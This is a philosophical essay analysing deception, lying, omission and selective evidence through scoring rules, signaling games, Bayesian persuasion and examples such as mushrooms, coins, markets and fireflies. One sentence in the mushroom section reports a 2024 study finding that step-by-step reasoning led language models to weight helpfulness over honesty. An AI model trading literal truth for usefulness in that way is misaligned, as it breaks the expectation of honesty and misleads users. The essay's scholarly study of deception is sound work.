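The accuracy view can count a rounded time as truthful because it improves the hearer's predictions. Suppose the hearer knows that people round to the nearest five minutes, and at first thinks every minute of the hour equally likely. When he hears "3:10", he divides his probability equally among the five minutes from 3:08 to 3:12. The probability he gives the true minute rises from 1/60 to 1/5, a gain of 3.6 bits on the logarithmic score. An exact answer would have given him 5.9 bits, but he doesn't need the extra precision. Sobel's definition, by contrast, makes the rounded answer a lie if "3:10" means exactly 3:10.

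### Usefulness before literal truth

These experiments tested a prediction of relevance theory, which the linguist Deirdre Wilson and the anthropologist Dan Sperber developed as an alternative to the philosopher Paul Grice's theory. Grice thought that conversation depends on rules that speakers normally follow, the most important being not to say what they believe to be false. David Lewis similarly held that people who share a language have a convention of being truthful in it. In *Truthfulness and Relevance*, Wilson and Sperber (2002) deny that any such rule applies to what speakers literally say. They argue that hearers expect to draw true conclusions from what a speaker says, even if it isn't literally true.

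In relevance theory, an utterance is more relevant the more it improves the hearer's knowledge and the less effort it takes to process. A patient learns more from "You have flu" than from "You are ill". "You have flu or 29 is the square root of 843" is also true, but it takes more effort to process than "You have flu" and he learns no more from it. Hearers accept the first interpretation that is as relevant as they had reason to expect, and then stop. When Mary suggests a cycling holiday in Holland because "Holland is flat", Peter concludes that the cycling will be easy. He could also conclude that Holland has no hills, which is false, but he has no reason to go that far.

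Lewis could answer that "flat" and "five o'clock" are true enough by the loose standards of ordinary talk. Wilson and Sperber have two good replies. First, if a lecturer says that her lecture starts at five, students mind if it starts at ten to five but not if it starts at ten past. A standard that allowed ten minutes either way would make both acceptable. Second, some loose talk isn't a matter of precision. A woman who says she must "run to the bank" may walk there quickly, but fast walking is not an approximate kind of running. Similarly, someone who asks for a Kleenex will accept another brand of tissue.

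Relevance theory is close to the accuracy view, since in both the value of an utterance depends on what the hearer learns from it, although in relevance theory it also depends on the effort he needs to understand it. Together with the time-telling experiments, relevance theory makes a strong case against requiring every sentence to be literally true. But it does not show that speakers may give people false beliefs whenever those beliefs are useful. Peter never comes to believe that Holland has no hills, and in every example of loose talk that Wilson and Sperber give, the speaker would be happy for the hearer to know exactly how loosely she was speaking.

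### Truth against usefulness in a game about mushrooms

To study what people do when a useful statement would leave the listener with a false belief, experimenters need a situation in which truth and usefulness conflict. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) explains that they don't conflict in Lewis's signalling games, because only one act earns a reward, so telling the listener the true state also tells him what to do. The paper introduces signaling bandits, a game in which every option has some value and the speaker can give only part of the information.

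*Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of game in two experiments. Linglib, a code library of linguistic theories, gives the details in *Signaling Bandits*. A listener chooses a mushroom whose value depends on its colour and texture. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth +1, a plain surface 0 and stripes −1. The speaker knows these values and can make one claim about one feature. The true claim "Green is +2" is useless if none of the listener's mushrooms is green, whereas the false claim "Spots are +2" can steer him to the best one.

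The model gives the speaker two goals. Truthfulness, T, is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. Relevance, R, depends on how well the listener can be expected to choose after hearing the claim. Leaving aside any cost of speaking, the speaker's overall score is

λR + (1 − λ)T

A speaker with λ = 0 cares only about truth, and one with λ = 1 only about the listener's choice.

Suppose the listener has three red mushrooms, one spotted, one plain and one striped, and at first thinks every feature is worth 0. He picks each mushroom with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the value he expects from it, so he doesn't always choose the one that looks best. If the speaker truthfully says "spots are +1", he picks the spotted mushroom 58% of the time and earns 0.36 on average. If she says "spots are +2", he picks it 79% of the time and earns 0.68. The exaggeration gains him 0.32 but lowers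 the speaker's truthfulness score by 2, so if R is the average amount he earns, she should exaggerate only if λ is above 0.86.

Linglib lists the values of λ that best fit the participants' choices. In the first experiment, people chose freely among 30 possible claims, and in the second they judged particular claims.

| Participants | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to be truthful | 0.35 | 0.15 |
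| Given no encouragement either way | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged to be useful | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Participants gave weight to both goals even when the experimenters pushed them toward one. Sumers and colleagues found that when the goals conflicted, people made a gradual trade-off instead of always putting one first. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) later used the game to test language models and found that step-by-step reasoning made them put more weight on helpfulness.

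These experiments show that people are reluctant to say something false even when it would help the listener with the choice in front of him. Linglib treats the results as a refutation of relevance theory, which it takes to predict that λ is 1, but this conclusion is premature because Wilson and Sperber define relevance by improvements in knowledge. A listener who believes that spots are worth +2 has learned something false, which may later lead him to choose a spotted mushroom over a better one.

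We can learn less from them about the accuracy view, because the model's truthfulness score measures only the claim, not the listener's resulting belief. Suppose we score the listener by the squared error of his estimate, and spots are really worth 1. His error is 1 both before the exaggeration, when he thinks they are worth 0, and after it, when he thinks they are worth 2. The exaggeration therefore left his beliefs no less accurate than they were at the start, but his error is 1 higher than if he had been told the truth.

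### A falsehood that corrects an overconfident listener

A referee put a harder case to Krauss. A speaker has a credence of 0.6 in some claim and knows that her listener's is 0.9. She also has good reason to think that, because of the evidence he has, he won't go much below 0.6 whatever she says. So she tells him that the claim is false, in order to bring him closer to her own view. If he settles at 0.6, the improvement she expects in his Brier penalty is

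(0.9 − 0.6)² − (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0.09

The speaker has said something she believes has only a 0.4 probability of being true. This could count as a lie under Marsili's condition, but it does not meet Krauss's worse-off requirement, because she expects the listener to be better off.

Krauss answers that most philosophers think a liar must intend to deceive, and this speaker intends to make her listener more accurate. He accepts that, for those who don't require such an intention, his account may exclude something that looks like a lie. He finds this acceptable because the account explains what is wrong with so many other statements, especially since the case is unusual and rather artificial.

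The case is less artificial than Krauss suggests. A listener who trusted the speaker as much as the one in the original rain example did would move from 0.9 to 0.69 without any special evidence to hold him there, and the speaker would still expect an improvement of 0.08. She expects to help him if he ends up anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9. People do much the same when they exaggerate their doubts to an overconfident friend.

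Krauss's appeal to intention is also incomplete. The speaker doesn't mean to deceive the listener about the claim itself, but she does mean him to think, wrongly, that she believes it is false. Suppose his credence that she thinks the claim more likely false than true rises from 0.3 to 0.8. His Brier penalty for that belief then rises from 0.09 to 0.64, far more than he gains on the claim itself. Krauss's requirement ignores this loss because it covers only the claim the speaker asserts.

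She could also have said that she was only 60% sure. If the listener had then moved halfway to her view, to 0.75, his expected penalty would have fallen by 0.07. The falsehood reduces the penalty by only about 0.01 more than this honest statement would have.

The speaker should also ask why the listener is so confident. He may know something that she doesn't, and if she treated his confidence as evidence, her own credence might rise to 0.8. Moving him from 0.9 to 0.69 would then do slightly more harm than good. The gain of 0.09 depends on her being right that his extra confidence provides no evidence.

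### Listeners who reason badly

The case illustrates a general objection. If a listener reasons badly, a true statement may make his beliefs less accurate, and a well-chosen falsehood may make them more accurate. On the accuracy view, the falsehood then seems to be the more truthful message, and a speaker who follows that view would have to treat her listeners as instruments to be adjusted.

This definition also makes honesty depend on who is listening. Krauss accepts this when there is one listener at a time, but speakers often address a crowd. Suppose the speaker who is 60% sure the claim is true tells a whole room that it is false. The overconfident people move from 0.9 to 0.69, which she expects to improve their penalties by 0.08 each. Undecided people move from 0.5 to 0.2, which she expects to worsen theirs by 0.15. Her statement informs the first group but misleads the second, and it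 helps on average only if at least 65% of the room started out overconfident. She could judge the same statement by the sincerity standard without knowing how many listeners were in each group.

Courts sometimes withhold true information from jurors who might reason badly about it. American judges may exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value, and they often keep out a defendant's past crimes because jurors might make too much of them. Goldman discussed this practice in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991). He accepted that people should use all the relevant evidence they have, but denied that those who control the evidence must always share all of it. He used the term "epistemic paternalism" for controlling what people hear in order to make their beliefs more accurate, and he thought it was sometimes justified.

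Suppose a juror's credence in guilt is 0.5, and learning of a past conviction should raise it to 0.6 but would raise it to 0.9. A judge who reasons correctly expects the juror to be less accurate than she is by 0.01 if she excludes the conviction and by 0.09 if she admits it. She therefore expects excluding it to make him more accurate by 0.08, even though he would know less.

Suppose the juror hears about the conviction by accident and moves to 0.9. The judge could falsely tell him that a higher court had overturned it. If he believed her and went back to 0.5, her lie would do as much good as excluding the conviction would have. No court would allow this, but a test that scores only the juror's credence in guilt gives the lie and the exclusion the same score. Krauss's requirement distinguishes them because the lie makes the juror less accurate about the conviction, which is what the judge's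 statement was about. The requirement doesn't help with the overconfident listener, because there the speaker's false statement is about the same question on which she makes him more accurate.

A defender of the accuracy view could reply that the view defines which messages are truthful, not which ones people should send. The distinction is fair, but it gives up much of the view's appeal. Krauss, for example, uses expected damage to explain blame, so he needs another reason to blame a speaker whose falsehood does good. The speaker's estimate of her listener is also least reliable when she is most tempted to correct him, because people readily mistake disagreement for bad reasoning.

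### Messages that still work when the listener knows the reason

Another reply adds the condition that a message is acceptable only if it would still improve the listener's accuracy once he knew why the speaker had chosen it. This handles many of the cases well. A stranger can say, "It's 3:08, but I said 3:10 because you didn't seem to need the exact time," and the asker loses nothing. If the land buyer explained why he had mentioned his record of building homes, the seller would stop believing that he planned to build more. The mushroom speaker's exaggeration would also fail the condition, because a listener who knew that she had added a point to push him toward the spotted one would subtract it.

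If the overconfident listener knew why the speaker had called the claim false, he would know that her credence in it was 0.6. He might adopt that figure or ignore it, but he would do the same if she had told him the figure directly. The falsehood would then help him no more than an honest statement of her uncertainty, so she would have no reason to use it.

The condition is ambiguous about how much the listener has to know. If a judge told jurors that she was withholding this defendant's past conviction because they would give it too much weight, she would reveal the conviction. But she can tell them that courts never mention past convictions, whether or not the defendant has any, and then they learn nothing from her silence. The condition is reasonable only if it requires the listener to know the speaker's general policy, not her reason on the particular occasion.

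In *Meta-Honesty*, LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a code of honesty that relies on the same distinction. He sees advantages in never saying anything literally false, including that people more easily believe someone known to keep the rule. But he would lie to Nazis who asked whether he was hiding Jews in his attic, so he can't call the rule absolute. He suggests that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and should also answer truthfully when asked what kinds of situations they would lie in. These questions should stay hypothetical so that the answers don't reveal actual secrets.

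Suppose a man tells a friend that he stayed at home last night. The friend knows that the man would lie to protect a fugitive but not to hide a trip to the cinema. Before hearing the answer, the friend's credences were 0.90 that the man stayed at home, 0.09 that he went to the cinema and 0.01 that he hid a fugitive. The answer rules out the cinema, so the other two credences rise to 0.989 and 0.011. Even if the answer was a lie, it gave the friend no evidence for staying at home over hiding a fugitive, and it slightly raised his credence that the man hid a fugitive, which was the truth.

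Yudkowsky thinks this softens the deception but doesn't make the lie harmless, because a real friend won't have every exception in mind when he hears an ordinary answer, even if they have discussed the code at length. The policy protects only a listener who remembers it and reasons from it correctly, so it gives the least protection to the listeners whose bad reasoning caused the problem. Yudkowsky therefore asks speakers to tell only lies they would defend even if the other person had never heard of the code.

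## Compared with what: silence, omission and selected evidence

Yudkowsky's code limits the false things a speaker may say, but a speaker who says nothing false can still leave things out. Whether the accuracy view counts an omission against her depends on the baseline. Suppose a key is in one of three drawers, and the listener thinks each is equally likely. The speaker knows it is in the first but says only, "It isn't in the third." He believes her, and his credences move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

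Fallis and Lewis compare the listener's new beliefs with his prior. He has made the same progress as the passer-by who turned over an empty cup, so on their account the speaker has not misled him. Sobel compares the listener's new beliefs with what he would have believed if the speaker had sent a different message. "It's in the first drawer" would have moved him to (1, 0, 0), so on Sobel's account the speaker has deceived him.

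### Keeping someone in the dark

Fallis and Lewis say that a speaker who merely stops a listener from learning more is "keeping someone in the dark", a phrase they take from the philosopher Thomas Carson. They grant that this can be sneaky but deny that everything sneaky is deceptive. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) similarly separates deception from withholding information, which it defines as intentionally failing to offer information that would help someone gain a true belief or correct a false one. Its example is failing to tell a prospective tenant that the previous tenant left because of noisy neighbours.

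Other researchers think that preventing someone from becoming better informed is enough to count as deception. Fallis and Lewis list several, including Fallis in an earlier paper. One attraction of this view is that the predatory firefly's flash still counts as deceptive after its prey have adapted.

Silence can mislead a listener even relative to his prior if he treats it as evidence. Suppose the tenant's credence that the neighbours are noisy is 0.2, and he thinks half of all landlords with noisy neighbours would mention them. When this landlord says nothing, his credence falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11. If the neighbours are noisy, his Brier penalty rises from 0.64 to 0.79. If he had thought that no landlord mentions noise, his credence would have stayed at 0.2, and the landlord's silence would have left him uninformed but not misled. With the prior as the baseline, silence misleads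 people only when they expect some candour, and it misleads them more the more candour they expect.

### Sobel's test

Write θ for the true state and μ(· | m) for the listener's credences after message m. Sobel calls m deceptive if the speaker could have sent another message, n, after which the listener would give θ some probability, and

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

Here p is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and ρ is a set of credences that gives the true state no probability at all. In other words, the listener's credences after m are what he would have believed after n, diluted with something completely wrong. For the key, n is "It's in the first drawer", p is 1/2 and ρ is certainty that the key is in the second drawer:

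(1/2, 1/2, 0) = 1/2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1/2 × (0, 1, 0)

The dilution always lowers the probability of the true state, so m gets a lower logarithmic score than n. The Brier score can rank them the other way. If the first state is true, and n would have left the listener at (0.2, 0.8, 0) while m leaves him at (0.18, 0.72, 0.10), then m is deceptive by Sobel's test. But the Brier penalty is 1.20 after m and 1.28 after n, because m makes him less confident in the false second state.

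Sobel thinks that a speaker must always have some way to avoid deceiving, and that she cannot deceive a listener who ignores her. He objects to using the prior as the baseline because it violates both conditions. Suppose a listener starts with a prior of 0.5 for rain and will become 80% sure of it whatever the speaker does, even if she keeps quiet, and the afternoon stays dry. Compared with his prior, every option open to her misleads him, although her choice makes no difference to what he believes. Sobel's own test meets both conditions, at least when the speaker has a finite number of messages to choose from.

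Mixed messages raise a stronger objection. Suppose the speaker, who knows that the key is in the first drawer, says, "It isn't in the third, and I'd try the second," and the listener moves to (0.45, 0.55, 0). His credence in the truth has risen from 0.33 to 0.45, and his Brier penalty has fallen from 0.67 to 0.61. Judged against his prior, she has informed him, even though she deliberately pointed him to the wrong drawer. He would have been better off if she had stopped after the first half of her sentence, which would have left him at (1/2, 1/2, 0). Sobel's test detects the misdirection without appealing to full disclosure, because (0.45, 0.55, 0) is a mixture of 90% (1/2, 1/2, 0) and 10% certainty that the key is in the second drawer.

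Fallis and Lewis could answer by scoring the two halves separately, since the second half on its own lowers his accuracy. But then the verdict depends on how we divide up what she said, and many misleading remarks can't be divided so neatly. The listener's prior is a poor baseline when a speaker can offset a falsehood with a useful truth.

Sobel's formula is also linked to harm. Suppose only one act is right in each state and every other act earns nothing, as when the listener has time to open only one drawer. Then for every deceptive message, another message would have served him at least as well. He opens the right drawer half the time after "It isn't in the third", and always after the full answer. Listeners with other needs call for other definitions. For someone guessing a number, being out by one may be better than being out by two, but Sobel's formula treats all false states alike.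 His slides for *Deception and Damage* (2023) therefore allow many meanings of "further from truth", while still judging beliefs against other possible beliefs. In a later talk, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024), Sobel presented a family of definitions and matched each to the preferences for which behaviour is deceptive exactly when it does harm.

### True reports that mislead together

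Omissions do more damage when the speaker also supplies other evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads two-thirds of the time, and the listener thinks the two equally likely. The speaker flips it ten times and gets five heads. She tells him about each of the heads and never mentions the tails.

Each report of heads multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by (2/3) / (1/2) = 4/3. A listener who starts at even odds and doesn't realise that the speaker is reporting only heads ends with odds of (4/3)⁵ = 4.21 to 1, a credence of 81%. Each of the five omitted tails would have multiplied the odds by (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3, so the full record gives odds of (4/3)⁵ × (2/3)⁵ = 0.55 to 1, a credence of 36%. The five reports were all true, but they raised his credence when the full record would have lowered it.

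The speaker has seen all ten flips, so her own credence that the coin is biased is 0.36. By Krauss's measure, she expects her selection to raise the listener's Brier penalty by (0.81 − 0.36)² − (0.50 − 0.36)² = 0.18. His actual accuracy still improves if the coin is biased, because her selection then cuts his penalty from 0.25 to 0.04. The full record would have raised it to 0.41.

It is hard to say which of her statements misled the listener. Suppose heads and tails alternate, starting with heads. After her first report, his credence is 57%, the same as hers. The second flip lands tails and she says nothing, so he stays at 57% while hers drops to 47%. After the third flip hers is 54%, but her report moves him to 64%. The first report was harmless, and the second misled him only because she had not reported the tails. A test that scores each message against the credences just before it eventually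 detects the problem, but it penalizes the second report, which is true, instead of the omission.

LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Much of the discussion there builds on an example from Yudkowsky (2007), *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, in which a salesman has a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he can choose what to mention. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the buyer treats each such fact as if he had come across it himself, a salesman with enough facts to choose from can make him believe anything. Yudkowsky concludes that the buyer's evidence includes both the blue stamp and the salesman's choice to mention it.

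*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) shows how much that matters with a calculation. A coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and a truthful reporter says that the fourth, sixth and ninth of ten flips landed heads. If she chose those flips before seeing them, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. But if she reports every head and only heads, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6%. Even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time gives about 100 tails in ten thousand flips, so a reporter who mentions only tails has enough of them to suggest that it nearly always lands tails.

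Evidence can be selected without anyone intending it. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes how researchers and journals may select findings because they are statistically significant, surprising or in line with theory, which biases the published estimates and distorts what readers conclude from them. Davis imagines a town where people lose friends and promotions if they report too many facts that favour the rival party. Of nine relevant facts, three favour each party and three favour neither. Open partisans mention only six of them. More scrupulous residents mention all nine between them, but each can safely report only one unwelcome fact for every three welcome ones. On Davis's measure of how evenly the town hears the facts, the partisans score 2.58 and the scrupulous residents 3.03, out of a maximum of 3.17. The figures depend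 on invented assumptions, as Davis says, but they show how a community can distort its picture of the world without any member saying something false.

### A listener who started out knowing nothing

In the coin example, the selected reports left the listener worse off than his prior, so they fail against both baselines. The baselines give different results for a case in *Algorithms of Deception!*, another LessWrong essay. A customer needs to know how often each of four outcomes occurs, especially outcome 4, because its frequency determines how much she should buy from a supplier. The supplier is also her source of information. In one version, he reports every 4 but only a fifth of the other outcomes. In another, he reports every outcome but describes both 1s and 4s as "one or four", and she counts half of those reports as 1s and half as 4s.

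The essay gives her estimates after a long run of reports. The table adds a starting point, where she thinks all four outcomes are equally likely, and shows how much higher her average Brier penalty would be than that of someone who knew the true frequencies.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Extra Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 50% | 25% | 19% | 6% | 0 |
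| Starting point | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.102 |
| After selected reports | 40% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 0.049 |
| After merged reports | 28% | 25% | 19% | 28% | 0.096 |

Both suppliers improve her overall score, so neither has misled her relative to this prior. Yet she buys four times as much as she needs from one, or more from the other, and in the essay she accuses them of lying. The essay defines deception as communication that systematically makes a listener's predictions less accurate than if she had reasoned the same way from direct observations or honest reports. That baseline seems right here. People who know little about a subject depend most on what others tell them, and a comparison with their prior protects them least, because almost any information would improve their predictions.

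### Whether the speaker must tell everything

Critics can rightly object that Sobel's formula demands total disclosure. Suppose the speaker can reveal the true state and the listener would believe her. Any credences short of certainty in the truth are then a dilution of (1, 0, 0), with p equal to the probability they give to the true state. Under his formula, the speaker is therefore deceptive if she raises the listener's credence in the truth from 1% to 99% when she could have made him certain, or if she stays silent and leaves him at his prior.

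Sobel recognizes that his definition may find "too much" deception. He also says that deception need not harm anyone, and suggests that a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis may be protecting the patient. This makes the definition consistent, but "deceptive" then loses most of the accusation it usually carries. If the word applies to everyone who knows something and doesn't mention it, we need another test to identify which omissions matter.

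Privacy is the clearest reason for such a test. A woman who doesn't tell her colleagues about her illness could have made their beliefs more accurate, but they have no claim to the information. If one of them asks, she can decline to answer, though she may not be as free to say that her hospital visits are evening classes. The prior baseline explains this difference better than Sobel's, because declining leaves her colleague's beliefs roughly unchanged, provided that she also declines such questions when she is well.

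A listener's limited attention doesn't always justify selective reporting. If a coin lands heads five times in ten flips, "five heads in ten" supports the same credence that the coin is biased as the full list of flips, and takes less time to say than five separate reports of heads. When a good summary like this exists, the speaker can't use lack of time as an excuse for a slanted one. Many subjects have no such summary, and then what the speaker says should be compared with other messages the listener could actually take in.

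The available words impose a similar limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel's *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender who has to use a language that fits her information badly, like a job applicant whose grades only roughly reflect her ability. She faces a penalty for untruth when she departs from what the language prescribes, and a penalty for deception when she leaves the receiver with an estimate that differs from her own. Suppose she knows her ability exactly, and the error in her grades varies as much as ability does. By the paper's equations, if she faces only the penalty for untruth, her report accounts for half the variation in ability. Adding an equally weighted penalty for deception raises this to 72%, because she corrects for part of the error in her grades, although she also exaggerates more. If a rule required her to recite her grades in full, her report would be more literal but less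 informative.

The listener's question also matters. If he asked whether the key was in the third drawer, "It isn't" answers him completely, and no other message could have made him more accurate about that. The same words are an evasion if he asked where the key was. But a rule that speakers need only answer questions would favour speakers who know things that nobody will think to ask about. The tenant can't ask why the last tenant left if it hasn't occurred to him that there was a reason.

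Consumer law deals with this by asking what would matter to the buyer. According to Sobel, the US Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive only if it misleads, would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, and has a material effect on him. The Commission states explicitly in its guidelines that leaving out information can be deceptive. Sobel's own definition of deception doesn't require a material effect, which he treats as part of damage instead. The Commission's version is more useful for deciding what a seller must disclose, because it doesn't require her to mention everything she knows about the product.

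Some roles permit selection that would be dishonest elsewhere. A defence lawyer may report only the heads because the prosecutor will report the tails, and a juror who hears both reports arrives at 36%, as he should. According to Yudkowsky, the theory behind most legal processes is that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and that between them they have a motive to produce all the evidence. He thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when a question has two sides, but less well when it has many. It also fails if only one side is represented. A doctor or financial adviser has no opponent to present the other side, and her client relies on her because he can't check the record himself, so he can reasonably expect her to present the evidence on both sides.

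These considerations suggest comparing a message with the best one that the listener could reasonably expect from someone in the speaker's position. By this standard, the supplier and the financial adviser who selects evidence are at fault, but the woman who keeps her illness to herself is not. However, no scoring rule determines what a listener may reasonably expect. The accuracy view can measure how much worse an omission left the listener's predictions, but it needs a separate account of duties to determine whether the speaker owed him the omitted information.

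Even where nobody could demand disclosure, a speaker can have good reasons to do more than avoid saying false things. Suppose a researcher applies for a grant and leaves out her main doubts about the project. If the funder knows that applicants do this, he has to guess at her doubts, and he may guess worse ones. If he doesn't know they do this, he can't tell her that another team has already solved the problem she is worried about. A speaker who chooses each truth for its effect relies on her own forecast of that effect, and she is most likely to choose the message whose benefits she has overestimated. If she explains what she thinks, the listener can use knowledge that she lacks. She can do this without reciting every detail or ignoring his feelings, though it is riskier with someone who wants to use the information against her.

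She can often avoid both total disclosure and a false impression by describing her selection. If she says "I'm only going to tell you about the heads", a listener who knows there were ten flips can work out the rest. Davis recommends this to people who would suffer for reporting unwelcome facts, and concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". It works less well when mentioning the selection would give away the secret, as with the judge and the past conviction.

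## Listeners who already allow for deception

Even if a speaker doesn't say how she selected what to report, a listener can allow for her selection if he knows how speakers like her behave. This creates the most serious formal problem for the accuracy view. A speaker's policy is how often she sends each message in each state of the world. If a listener knows the policy and updates on it correctly, her messages can't lower his accuracy on average, however dishonest the policy is.

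### A market where some sellers lie

Suppose half of all goods are sound and half are bad. Sellers of sound goods always say "sound". Half of the sellers of bad goods also say "sound", and the other half say "bad". Out of 100 buyers, 75 hear "sound", and 50 of those get sound goods. A buyer who knows this raises his credence that the goods are sound from 1/2 to 2/3 when he hears "sound", and lowers it to 0 when he hears "bad".

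| Goods | Seller says | How often | Buyer's credence in the truth | Change in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | "sound" | 50% | 1/2 to 2/3 | +0.42 bits |
| Bad | "sound" | 25% | 1/2 to 1/3 | −0.58 bits |
| Bad | "bad" | 25% | 1/2 to 1 | +1.00 bits |

The messages improve buyers' predictions by 0.31 bits on average, but each false "sound" worsens its buyer's prediction by 0.58 bits. These false messages are misleading by Fallis and Lewis's test, and they benefit the sellers who send them. A policy can therefore include deceptive messages without being deceptive as a whole.

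A game described by Shea and colleagues has the same structure. High-quality males always give a costly courtship signal, and low-quality males sometimes give it too. In the version that Fallis and Lewis discuss, a low-quality male's signal lowers the female's probability that he is low-quality from 3/4 to 1/2. That is also a loss of 0.58 bits, and the males' policy also gives females 0.31 bits of information on average.

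### Why the average cannot be negative

Write p(s) for the prior probability of state s, π(m | s) for how often the speaker sends message m in that state, and P(m) for how often she sends it overall. A listener who knows her policy updates to

q(s | m) = p(s) π(m | s) / P(m)

If the state is s, his logarithmic score changes by log₂(q(s | m) / p(s)). Averaging over all messages and states gives

average gain = Σₘ P(m) Σₛ q(s | m) log₂(q(s | m) / p(s))

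Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between state and message. To show that it is never negative, we need only the fact that the natural logarithm of x is never greater than x − 1. For any message,

Σₛ q(s | m) ln(p(s) / q(s | m)) ≤ Σₛ q(s | m) (p(s) / q(s | m) − 1) = Σₛ p(s) − Σₛ q(s | m) ≤ 0

The sums cover the states still possible after the message, so the q's add up to 1 and the p's to at most 1. Inverting the fraction inside the logarithm reverses the sign, so the gain from each message, averaged over the states, is at least 0. It is 0 only if the message leaves the listener's credences unchanged.

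Every other proper score gives the same result. After hearing a message, a listener who knows the policy has credences that match how often each state occurs when he hears that message. By the definition of a proper score, he can't expect to do better by going back to his prior, and since his credences match the frequencies, this expectation is right on average. In the market, the buyers' average Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.17.

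The proof works for each message separately, so hearing "sound" helps buyers on average, by 0.08 bits. On the logarithmic score, a similar argument works for each state. Even buyers of bad goods gain 0.21 bits on average, because half of them hear the truth. Losses can therefore occur only for particular combinations of message and state.

If a state always produces the same message, that message can't lower the state's probability. In that case π(m | s) = 1, so q(s | m) = p(s) / P(m), which is at least p(s). A seller of bad goods can therefore mislead a well-informed buyer only if other sellers of bad goods sometimes tell the truth. The next table shows results for different shares of bad-goods sellers who lie.

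| Sellers of bad goods who say "sound" | Buyer's credence, after "sound", that the goods are bad | Loss from each false "sound" | Average gain from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 2.46 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 50% | 33% | 0.58 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 90% | 47% | 0.08 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

When every seller of bad goods lies about their quality, buyers who expect this judge the goods no less accurately after hearing the lie than before. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* quotes an executive who asked, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?"

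### Free evidence and persuasion

The statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result in 1967. Someone who can look at free evidence before choosing what to do, and who will update on it correctly, never expects to do worse by looking. He can still do whatever he would have done without the evidence, and he will switch only if the evidence leads him to expect a better result from another act. The result about accuracy is the special case where the act is to state a probability and success is measured by its score.

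Suppose sound goods are worth £3 more than their price and bad goods £5 less. A buyer who ignores what sellers say would lose an average of £1 per purchase, so he buys nothing. If he buys whenever he hears "sound", then over 100 offers he gains £150 on 50 sound items and loses £125 on 25 bad ones. Listening leaves him £25 better off, even though sellers deceived him 25 times.

This helps explain why animals keep responding to unreliable signals. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2013), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, explain that high rates of false signals can last if ignoring a true signal is very harmful and responding to a false one does little harm. If ignoring a true alarm does 50 times as much harm as fleeing from a false one, an animal is better off fleeing, on average, as long as more than one alarm in 51 is true.

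The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied the speaker's side in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their model, the speaker commits in advance to a policy that the listener knows. The listener's credences after the various messages must then average to his prior, but the speaker can choose how to spread them. In their main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor arranges investigations that incriminate every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. This incriminates 60% of all defendants, and the judge convicts every one of them because half are guilty.

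The judge's credences improve by 0.28 bits on average, but his verdicts don't improve. He is right 70% of the time, the same as if he acquitted everyone. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as full disclosure would have produced. So a speaker can design a policy entirely for her own ends and still pass the test of average accuracy.

### What the average leaves out

These results require the listener to know the policy. Suppose buyers think that only 5% of sellers of bad goods lie, when in fact half do. A buyer who hears "sound" then gives the goods a 5% chance of being bad, when the true chance is 33%. On average, listening to the sellers makes buyers' predictions 0.13 bits worse than ignoring them would. Buyers usually learn how often sellers lie from goods that turn out to be bad, so many of them suffer this loss before they learn the policy.

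But it would be too strict to say that a receiver can be deceived only if it doesn't know that the sender deceives. Fallis and Lewis think deception should be possible even when the receiver knows this, as in poker, so they assume that the receiver responds in the best way to the sender's strategy. In their game with three types of female and three calls, an amphibious female's terrestrial call misleads a male that responds as well as he can, although the females' policy as a whole gives him 1.08 bits of information.

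The choice of baseline matters here too. If every seller told the truth, every buyer would gain a full bit. If half the sellers of bad goods lie, buyers lose an average of 0.69 bits of that. More than two fifths of this loss falls on people who bought sound goods from honest sellers, because they can no longer fully believe what they hear. If all the sellers of bad goods lie, buyers lose the whole bit. An honest policy is therefore a better baseline than the prior for judging this market, although every failure to inform buyers then counts as damage.

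### The firefly's flash

Neither baseline works for a case that Skyrms made well known. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that approach. Davis, who made the earlier calculation about selected coin flips, gives numbers for a simplified version in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*. A male explores a patch of forest that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2.

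| | Mate | Predator | Nothing | Logarithmic score if a predator is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −2.58 |
| After a flash, when mimicry is new | 1 | 0 | 0 | minus infinity |
| After a flash, once the prey have adapted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −1.58 |

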